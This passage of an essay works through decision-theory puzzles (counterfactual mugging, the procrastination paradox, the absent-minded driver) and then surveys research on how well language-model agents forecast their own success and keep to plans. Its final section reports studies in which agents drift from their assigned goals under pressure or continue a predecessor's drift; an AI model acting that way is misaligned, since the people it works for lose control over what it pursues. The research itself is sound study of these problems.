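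Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, also from 2009, shows how much the two can differ. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000 only if she predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has landed tails, and she explains these rules and asks for the $100.

```
policy of paying after tails:    0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950
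policy of refusing after tails:  0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0
```

The updateless agent pays the $100. Evidential and causal agents refuse, because they know that the coin landed tails and that paying will bring them nothing. The updateless agent gives up the first of Herrmann and Rothfus's principles, since its only reason for paying is the payoff in the heads case, which didn't happen.

In Pay for Ignorance a resolute agent gets the 99 as well, but the two rules differ when the agent had no chance to plan. McClennen's resolute agent keeps to a plan that it actually adopted. Gallow points out that if someone put a resolute evidential agent straight into stage 2 and told it the prediction, with no earlier choice to make, it would refuse to pay the one paperclip. The updateless agent would pay, because it asks which policy would have been best and not which one it chose. In the counterfactual mugging,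 the agents act as follows after tails:

| Agent | Knew of the arrangement before the toss | First hears of it after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated | refuses | refuses |
| Resolute | pays | refuses |
| Updateless | pays | pays |

The sophisticated agent that knows about the prediction beforehand would pay up to $4,950 for a bond that forces it to pay after tails. The updateless agent doesn't need a bond, and it also gains from predictors it has never heard of.

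The obvious objection is that the agent loses $100 and gets nothing in return. Defenders answer that agents with this policy do better on average, which is true if the average is calculated from before the toss. That won't persuade someone who considers only what can still happen, just as the television viewer's resolution no longer persuades her after the first episode. Unlike her, the updateless agent never even made a resolution that it could cite as a reason to pay.

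A more serious difficulty is that the agent must keep choosing by its original prior. With these sums, it should pay if that prior gave heads a probability above 100/10,100, or about 1%. Two agents could agree on every fact about their situation, including that the coin landed tails, and still act differently because one of them once thought heads almost impossible. Later evidence can't settle which of them is right, because each still weighs its policies by the probabilities it started with.

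The prior also has to cover predictors that the agent will never meet. There might be a million possible lives, all equally likely at the start. The mugger's coin lands heads in one and tails in another. In a third, a different predictor gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse the mugger. A policy of paying brings in a total of 10,000 − 100 = $9,900, and a policy of refusing brings in $10,000. The agent should therefore refuse, even though the second predictor exists only in its prior. If it had thought that predictor half as likely, it should have paid.

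It is also unclear how much the agent should know at the point from which it evaluates its policy. Suppose the predictor replaces the coin with the ten-thousandth digit of pi and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit thinks odd and even are about equally likely, so it values the policy of paying at $4,950. If the digit is in fact odd, an agent whose prior contains all of arithmetic was always certain of that, and it values the same policy at −$100. A real agent knows some arithmetic at the outset and works out more later. If it evaluates its policy from a very early point, it has to disregard arithmetic it has since worked out, but if it uses a late point, it will refuse to pay.

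The agent could choose the moment when it adopted the rule. It would then pay a mugger who tosses her coin after that moment, but refuse one who had already made her prediction and tossed her coin. This answer is clear, but it brings the agent close to McClennen's view again, because its commitment again begins with a decision it actually made.

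## Endless horizons and agents that forget

Backward induction starts from the last choice, but some agents have no last choice. Suppose a coding agent maintains a program for as long as people use it. Each day the code is either tidy or tangled. When it is tidy, the agent adds a feature, which is worth 10 but leaves the code tangled. When it is tangled, the agent can either add a feature worth only 4 or clean up, which gains nothing that day but makes the code tidy again.

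The agent faces the same problem whenever the code is in the same condition, so the value of a situation doesn't depend on the date. The Bellman equation therefore loses its count of steps, and it gains a discount, γ:

```
V(s) = max over a in A(s) of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]
```

With γ at 0.9, a gain tomorrow counts for nine tenths as much as the same gain today. This may be because the agent cares less about later gains, or because it sees a 10% chance each day that people will stop using the program. Since the rate is constant, Strotz's result applies, and the passing of time alone won't make the agent change its plans.

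V is now on both sides of the equation. The agent needs a fixed point, which is a set of values that comes out unchanged when it puts them into the right-hand side. Value iteration finds one by repetition. The agent guesses the values, works out the right-hand side, takes the results as its new guess and starts again. From a first guess of zero, three rounds give:

| Round | Tidy | Tangled, if it adds a feature | Tangled, if it cleans up | Tangled, best option |
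|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 13.6 | 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 + 0.9 × 9 = 18.1 | 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 12.1 | 0.9 × 13.6 = 12.24 | 12.24 |

The values climb towards 52.6 for tidy code and 47.4 for tangled code. These pass the test, since 10 + 0.9 × 47.4 = 52.6 and 0.9 × 52.6 = 47.4. The best policy is to clean up whenever the code is tangled.

The discount makes the rounds converge. Suppose two first guesses differ by at most 1 in either situation. After one round, the values they give to any option differ by at most 0.9, because the guess enters only through the discounted part. The best option's value therefore also differs by at most 0.9. Each further round shrinks the gap by another tenth, so all guesses end up at the same fixed point. A first guess of zero is wrong by at most 52.6, and sixty rounds bring the error below 0.1. Without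 a discount, the gap might not shrink, and the values in this example would grow forever.

### Looking a few steps ahead

Three rounds starting from zero include only the gains of the next three days, so they also describe an agent that looks three days ahead. Many agents have to limit how far they look ahead because the tree grows too fast. When the code is tangled, an agent that looks only one day ahead compares 4 for adding a feature with 0 for cleaning up, so it adds a feature that day and every day after. Always adding features is worth 40, compared with 47.4 for cleaning up. Looking two days ahead is enough here, but if cleaning up took a week, the agent would have to look more than a week ahead to see any benefit.

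The agent can do better by using an estimate at the cut-off instead of zero. An error of 1 in that estimate changes a value ten steps earlier by only 0.35. Small errors can still add up to a large loss if they recur. If an agent looks one day ahead and its estimates are off by up to 1, it may overrate one option by 0.9 and underrate another by 0.9, and so choose an option that is 1.8 worse. If it does that every day, the loss can reach 1.8/(1 − 0.9) = 18.

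A cut-off that moves along with the agent can also make it put something off forever. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, but the agent must give up a fixed amount of utility each step to maintain it. At each step, the agent can tap the whole reservoir or keep it going. If the reservoir holds 10 and maintaining it takes 1 a day, an agent that looks three days ahead compares 10 now with 19, 38 and 77 on the following days, after subtracting upkeep, so it waits. It makes the same kind of comparison every day, so it gives up 1 a day forever and never taps the reservoir.

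Looking further ahead doesn't help, because whatever day the agent picks to tap the reservoir, the next day would be better. The agent therefore has no best plan, but it must not wait every time. A known last day would solve the problem, but a discount factor of 0.9 would not, because 20 tomorrow is still worth 18 today. Discounting guarantees a fixed point only if the agent's possible gain in one step is limited, and with this reservoir it is unlimited.

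### The button that nobody presses

An agent can postpone forever even when it gains nothing by waiting. Suppose it wants someone to press a button, no matter when. It can press the button now or leave it to its later self, which has the same goal. The later self will either press the button or leave it alone because it has proved that a still later self will press it. Since the agent trusts its later self's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button either way, and does nothing. Every later self reasons the same way, so nobody presses it.

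Without discounting, an agent's values can satisfy the Bellman equation even if it puts off a reward forever. Suppose pressing a button is worth 1 on any day. If reaching tomorrow with the button unpressed is also worth 1, then waiting today is worth 1, which is as good as pressing it. A value of 1 for every day therefore satisfies the equation, even for an agent that never presses the button and actually gets 0. If there were a last day, the agent would have to press the button then, and the values for earlier days would be calculated from that press.

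The name comes from Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), a note from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop. It reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving things. A system is sound if everything it proves is true. A result of the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own soundness. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that an agent about to rewrite itself therefore can't even prove that the reasoning it already uses is sound.

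One way round this is to give each self a different system and have each system prove that the next is sound. The theorem shows that if the series never ends, every system in it describes only "nonstandard" numbers, which include extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Such a system can be consistent and still prove that somebody presses the button on some day n, even though nobody presses it on any day that ever comes.

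Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an agent must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will, in which case it may do as it likes. Suppose an agent's probability that it or a later agent will press is below 1. Then its probability that a later agent will press is also below 1, so it must press, which makes a press certain and contradicts the assumption. If their beliefs are consistent, every agent is therefore certain that it or a later agent will press. This means each agent is also certain that a later one will press, so none of them has to.

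Each self has good reason to trust its successor, which is just as able and well-meaning as itself. The problem, as a comment on the post explains, is that the argument is a recursion without a base case. If the first self allowed ten delays and each later self allowed one fewer, one of them would have to press. An agent can safely leave a task to its successors if something besides their trust in one another, such as a deadline, forces one of them to act.

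Trusting a successor in general also takes more than trusting it with one action. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* observes that the first agent must endorse in advance every judgment the second might make. The paper's simplest remedy is to let the second agent prove theorems but never act, or, if an agent rewrites itself, to bar it from changing parts of its own code. These restrictions avoid the problem but make a successor much less useful.

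One reader of the post on reflective oracles found the paradox hard to take seriously, because many methods fail on infinite problems and such problems seem very unlikely. Another replied that people see at once that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal theory that doesn't capture this leaves out part of how people reason. He attributes this answer to Fallenstein and Soares in *Vingean Reflection*, a paper on how an agent can reason reliably about much more intelligent versions of itself. Discounting removes the paradox, since not pressing the button now is then worth at most 0.9. But an agent that discounts must also judge a civilisation that ends after some very long time to be almost as good as one that never ends, and not everyone accepts that.

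### Satan's apple

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a man in Purgatory whom God offers two days in Heaven in exchange for one day in Hell. After each day in Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He always accepts, so he never leaves Hell. His mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

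Their next case does not depend on that mistake. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take any number of them, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from the Garden. She wants above all to stay and, after that, to eat as much apple as she can. Satan points out that she does better to take piece 1, whatever she does about the other pieces. If she takes finitely many others, she gets more apple and can still stay, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway. The same is true of every other piece, so Eve takes them all and God expels her.

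Arntzenius and colleagues think Satan's argument fails if Eve chooses all her pieces at once. The argument works for finite choices, such as picking an outfit. If one pair of trousers goes better than the others with everything else in the wardrobe, the best outfit must include it. But Eve has no best set of pieces, because she could add one more to any finite set. She should choose some large finite number, and her preferences don't determine which one.

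The case is harder if she decides about one piece after another, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. Suppose she is sure that no choice of hers will influence any later one. Then she is right to take each piece when she comes to it. She might plan to take a million pieces and stop, but when she reaches the next piece, she will have the same reason to take it. She can't use backward induction, because there is no last piece to reason back from. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that rationality here requires her to lose the Garden. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. The adviser for piece 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take it. An evidential adviser who thought the others were like him would treat his refusing as evidence that they would refuse too,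 but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal theorists and reject that reasoning.

They conclude that Eve loses because she can't bind herself. If she could commit irrevocably to taking only the first million pieces, she would stay in the Garden and have nearly all the apple. Like Gallow's paperclip agent, she would benefit from binding herself even though her tastes never change. But the commitment would have to be extremely strong. If it left an independent one-in-ten-million chance of her taking each later piece, she would still take infinitely many with probability 1.

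*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* attributes the problem to a "discontinuity at infinity". If the whole apple is worth 1 and expulsion is worth −100, Eve's payoff approaches 1 as she takes more pieces, but is −99 if she takes them all. The paper notes that someone could use such an agent as a money pump, much like an agent with circular preferences, even though her preferences have no obvious defect.

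In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Meacham rejects the defence that a decision rule is blameless if it leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves. He argues that this defence would have surprising effects on other debates in decision theory. Rabinowicz's ornament buyer too could keep her money by binding herself to refuse every offer, so if the defence excuses Eve's way of choosing, it seems to excuse circular preferences as well. Rabinowicz would welcome that result, but many people who find Eve blameless would not.

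### The absent-minded driver

Eve knows which piece she has reached. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) considers an agent that doesn't know where it is in its own decision tree. In its example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, the second leads home, and if he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel.

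```
first exit ── continue ── second exit ── continue ── motel 1
    │                         │
  leave                     leave
    │                         │
  danger 0                  home 4
```

The exits look the same, and when the driver reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Under backward induction, he would continue at the first exit and leave at the second, but he can't follow a plan that treats them differently. He gets 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he always continues.

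He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the plan is worth

```
p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²
```

The plan's expected value is highest where 4 − 6p = 0, which gives p = 2/3 and a value of 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that randomising can beat every fixed plan only for an agent that may face the same choice twice on one path without being able to tell the two occasions apart.

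Now he sees an exit. On this plan, he reaches the second exit on two out of every three trips, and the first on all of them, so he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he thinks of his present choice of p as settling what he does at both exits. From the first exit he expects 4p − 3p², as before, and from the second he expects p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. His overall expectation is

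```
0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²
```

which is highest at p = 1/3. He now wants to continue only half as often as he planned, although his tastes are the same and he always knew that he would see an exit. If he acted this way at every exit, he would average only 1.

Robert Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. On their view, as Piccione and Rubinstein describe it, the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him and should hold the other choice fixed. Suppose that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. His two options are then worth:

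```
leave now:     0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
continue now:  0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
```

Leaving and continuing are equally good, so he has no reason to change his probability of continuing from 2/3. No other probability is stable. The larger the probability p with which he plans to continue, the more likely he thinks it is that he is at the second exit. Leaving is worth 4p/(1 + p) and continuing is worth (4 − 2p)/(1 + p), which are equal only when p is 2/3. He would rather leave if p is higher and continue if it is lower.

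In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why the driver should think that changing his mind at one exit gives him no information about what he will do at the other, where he will be in exactly the same position. Treating the two choices as made by separate agents can also produce plans that no single driver could follow. If one agent always leaves, the other always continues, and each is equally likely to come first, their average payoff is 2. If the driver cannot randomise, holding the other choice fixed gives him no stable choice, because he would rather continue if he planned to leave and would rather leave if he planned to continue.

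Other answers depend on how his beliefs change with his choice. The 1/3 came from a belief of 3/5, which fits only a driver who continues with probability 2/3. If he keeps treating his choice as settling both exits but adjusts his belief to match it, he comes to rest at p = 4/9. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, include the time in their description of each possibility and arrive at about 0.53, which they say is the only answer that protects him from a sure loss to a clever bookmaker. The same number appears in the comments on a LessWrong post by Wei Dai, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, where one reader objects that the calculation counts trips past both exits twice, although they pay only once. Judged from the bar, the answers compare as follows:

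| How the driver reasons at an exit | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The other choice is fixed | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Milano and Perea's updating | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| This choice settles both, and his belief matches it | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| This choice settles both, and his belief stays at 3/5 | 1/3 | 1.00 |

The driver gets paid once per trip, so he does best by continuing with probability 2/3, though bets offered separately at each exit might justify 0.53. Wei Dai advises working out the best plan again at each exit and carrying it out, as an updateless agent would. The driver then doesn't need to remember having planned, and he never uses the probability of being at the first exit. Some readers of Wei Dai's post find that unsatisfying, since the probability seems relevant. Piccione and Rubinstein also think the driver should obviously keep to the best plan, although they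 have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

The driver's two choices are linked much as an agent's choice and a prediction are in Newcomb's problem, but *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* observes that poor memory alone creates the link here. The same structure appears if an organisation gives one instruction to many agents who can't tell which stage of a job they have reached. Piccione and Rubinstein credit this interpretation to a 1957 paper by Isbell. A record of what has already happened removes the problem in either case. If the driver could leave himself a reliable note after passing the first exit, he would get home every time, so the note would be worth up to 4 − 4/3, or about 2.67.

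## How well language-model agents foresee and keep to their own plans

The coding agent should start its rewrite only if the chance that it will press on after a failed test is below one third. So far we have taken that chance as given, but a real agent has to estimate it. Most coding agents today run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers connect the model to tools and let it act in a loop until it finishes the job. Researchers have tested how well these models predict their own answers and judge their chances of success, how far ahead they can reason, and how closely they keep to plans.

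### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Binder and colleagues took this as a sign that the first model had privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same records doesn't have.

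Later studies have weakened that conclusion. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that one model may predict another badly only because their training differed. Its own test, which uses no extra training, asks a model, for example, whether a sentence is grammatical, and compares the answer with the probability the model gives the sentence when predicting text. The model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a nearly identical model, although they should have if it had privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar reply to Binder, that models predict each other better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself.

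Another test concerns temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. A model can often tell from a sentence it has just written whether its temperature was high or low. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) gave other models the same prompt and sentence and asked them to make the same judgment. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the model that wrote the sentence had no advantage, because its answer depended on the style of the text, which the other models could also see. In the set-ups that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examines, a simple statistical model given only a numerical encoding of the question does as well as the language model at reporting on the language model.

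The best recent evidence on the other side is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). It replaces a model's explanation of its own answer with one by a different-family model that gave the same answer. The original explanations were consistently better for predicting the first model's behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. But models from different families differ in many ways, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

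Hájek argued that a deliberating agent usually has more evidence than anyone else about what it will choose. Language models seem to have little or no such advantage. This matters less for planning, because an agent can use a good forecast from any source, including another model. A bigger limitation is that these experiments mostly concern single answers to short questions, whereas the coding agent has to predict a choice it will make after hours of work, in response to test results it hasn't seen.

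### Judging the chance of success

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) comes closer to that situation. In its first experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most could tell better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, and only Anthropic's Claude models showed a trend of improvement.

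In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row and decided whether to accept each one. A job paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model could see how its earlier jobs had turned out. If p is the chance of success, accepting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so the model should accept when p is above one half. Barkan and colleagues picked the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do any given one. On average, a model that accepted every offer would break even, and a model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer.

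In 512 runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell to about half by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. It had become more cautious but no better at predicting which jobs it would fail. All the models still predicted success more than half the time after repeated failures.

The models decided roughly as an expected-utility maximiser would given their forecasts, so their mistake was forecasting too high a probability. The coding agent would make the same kind of mistake if it estimated its chance of pressing on at 10% when the true chance was 50%.

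In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but also gained it slowly on tasks they were failing. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did no better than the others.

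An agent like this is most optimistic when it has to decide whether to roll back, but the experiment doesn't show what it would choose. A forecast of success combines the chance that the agent will choose badly with the chance that the task is too hard for it. A bond helps with bad choices, but an agent does better to decline a task that is too hard. The first two experiments also ran with the models' hidden reasoning switched off, because a model could otherwise have solved the task while making its forecast. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their developers have since replaced.

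### Estimating reliability from a record

An agent that misjudges itself can rely on its track record instead of its own judgement. The best-known records come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating a model's success rate to those times. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. As METR explains on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these lengths measure how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it.

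Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to turn a horizon into the reliability of each step. Suppose that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of the work, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of completing a task then falls like the amount left of a radioactive substance:

```
S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀)

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322
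```

Here t is the length of the task, S(t) is the chance of completing it, and T₅₀ and T₈₀ are the 50% and 80% horizons. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has a 92% chance of getting through any one hour and a 71% chance of getting through any four, regardless of how much it has already done.

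For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise, to the 0.322 expected from a constant failure rate. Claude Opus 4.5 fits much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures on its older set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant failure rate, a model with that 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. A model with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes would complete only about 9% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with 50% on the fitted curve. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is almost eleven times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found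 a factor of four to six.

Opus 4.5 does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. One possible reason is that its risk of failing drops as it gets further into a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord adopted this view of AI agents in general and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. He relied on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve and found that the failure rate declined for every model. Ord remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, because its failure rate declined about as fast as other models' despite its unusual horizons.

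The other possibility is that the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of all eight-hour jobs are easy for an agent, with a 1% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. The agent gets through the first four hours in 69% of its jobs. Of those remaining jobs, 70% are easy, so the agent gets through the last four hours in 80% of the remaining jobs. The second half looks safer even though the hourly risk within each job stays the same. The coding agent that was unsure whether it was careful or careless needed the same kind of calculation.

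METR's data show a lot of this variation. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The steps within a task can differ just as much. *LEAD* (2026) tested OpenAI models on a long checker-jumping puzzle and examined the moves they found hardest, where they tended to lose count in a long row of identical pieces. On one such move, GPT-5.2 gave one answer in 78 of 100 attempts and a different answer in the other 22, so at least 22 attempts were wrong. A plan that includes that move is much more likely to fail than one would expect from its length.

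In the single-author preprint *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a horizon curve alone can't separate the two explanations. Running each task more than once can help. In the example, the chance that two separate attempts at a four-hour job both succeed is 54.5%, the same as the chance that one attempt at an eight-hour job succeeds. These chances are equal whenever the failure rate within each task is constant. If two attempts both succeed more often than one attempt at a job twice as long, the risk must be rising within tasks, and if less often, it must be falling.

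Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data, the evidence pointed to a rising risk. The newer data are less clear, because that result disappears if the analysis includes only tasks on which METR had timed people. All of this assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, and METR never observed the same task at two lengths. The small ratio for Opus 4.5 is therefore no reason for an agent to expect less risk in the second half of a job. To estimate how reliable its later steps will be, an agent should look at repeated attempts at similar work. It should revise that estimate during the job only if it can check that the earlier steps succeeded.

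Estimates of very high reliability are even less certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord compares two curves that fit the existing data about equally well, and one gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the other's.

Long horizons have become hard to measure too. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66. In January 2026, METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, but only to 31. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. In March, METR (2026) had already described a correction to its statistical method that lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The results also don't carry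 over to other kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put horizons for using a computer by sight at 40 to 100 times shorter.

METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Models did less well where success depends on judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations the models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The commentator Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI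 are Wrong* that, in OpenAI's own figures for real research work, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart implied.

### Looking ahead and reasoning backwards

To work backwards, an agent has to know where a series of moves would lead. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) asked models to work out the position in a game several moves later. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell almost linearly as the number of moves grew. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B did worse and its scores were erratic, which suggests that some of its correct answers were luck. Disguising the games' vocabulary lowered every model's score. For the two Gemini models, the drop grew with the number of moves, so some of their apparent foresight came from recognising familiar words.

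Reasoning models can write out intermediate positions, but they still have to look ahead silently before writing each step. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) extends this silent look-ahead to a limited extent by training models on gradually deeper problems. It also cites earlier work in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed at modest depths, even when they could write without restriction.

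*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) calculates how much reward an agent can lose by looking only a short way ahead. If the important rewards lie just beyond the point where the agent stops looking, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to the length of the task divided by the depth of the look-ahead. The calculation assigns zero value to everything past that point, as did the agent that never cleaned up its tangled code.

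Even a model that can look ahead may not reason backwards from the end. The standard test is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, where backward induction implies that both players should defect from the start. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) judged models against this standard, but according to a later correction, the prompts didn't mention that there would be 15 rounds. In each round, a player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. Against an opponent who cooperates until someone defects, cooperating scores at least as well as defecting if there is always at least an even chance of another round. The models' cooperation was therefore no evidence that they couldn't reason backwards.

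*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used games with a random end. When each round had a 75% chance of being the last, Google's Gemini soon switched to defecting. OpenAI's model kept cooperating, and only 30% of its explanations mentioned how long the game might last. These games test whether a model responds to the likely length of the game, but they don't test backward induction because they have no fixed last round. The explanations may also be unreliable, since *Agentic Large Language Models* cites research in which models used hints but mostly didn't mention them in their written reasoning.

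*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives a cleaner result, though it tested only models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model cooperated more when the end of the game was uncertain than when it was fixed, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens depending on temperature. The other models behaved the same way in both cases. No model defected in the last round of the fixed game, although backward induction requires at least that. The paper concludes that the largest model recognised the type of game and recalled a suitable strategy rather than working one out round by round.

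Other researchers have reported that larger models do defect in the last round. But the models could be recalling this move from textbooks, and finding it takes only one step of reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) provides better evidence of how deeply models reason. In its tests, a model is told how many layers of reasoning its opponent uses and has to go one layer further. Nearly all the models mostly acted at the right depth. Players in the centipede game, however, aren't told how deeply their opponent reasons.

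### Keeping to a plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight variations of a plan. Without a plan, the agents fell back on habits from their training, which were often incomplete. A standard plan helped them fix more problems, and periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved results further. A poor plan led to worse results than having no plan. The value of keeping to a plan therefore depends on how good the plan is, as defenders of resolute choice would accept. But the agents were given their plans, so the study measures how well they follow instructions more than how well they keep to plans they made themselves.

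*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) is about plans that agents state themselves. Its scoring guide separates following a plan from succeeding at the task, since an agent can faithfully carry out a bad plan. If an agent openly revises its plan, the guide scores its later actions against the revised version. This is fair to an agent that has learned something new, but an agent that rewrites its plan at every temptation could also get a perfect score. Telling a resolute agent from a naive one would require a separate judgment about whether each revision was justified.

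Over long runs, an agent can also drift from the goal itself. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) followed agents over more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. All of the agents tended to drift further from their assigned goal when they had to adapt over a long period under pressure to do something else. They seemed to drift partly because, as the record of a run grew, they increasingly continued patterns in it.

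More recent models resist direct pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), models told to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits mostly kept to that goal when the researchers pushed them towards another. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. An agent's record thus affects its later choices much as an adopted plan does in wise choice, except that the influence is harmful and the agent never adopted a plan. How well a model ranked conflicting instructions did not reliably predict how well it resisted drift. Both studies deliberately put the agents under pressure, so they don't measure how often agents drift in ordinary use.

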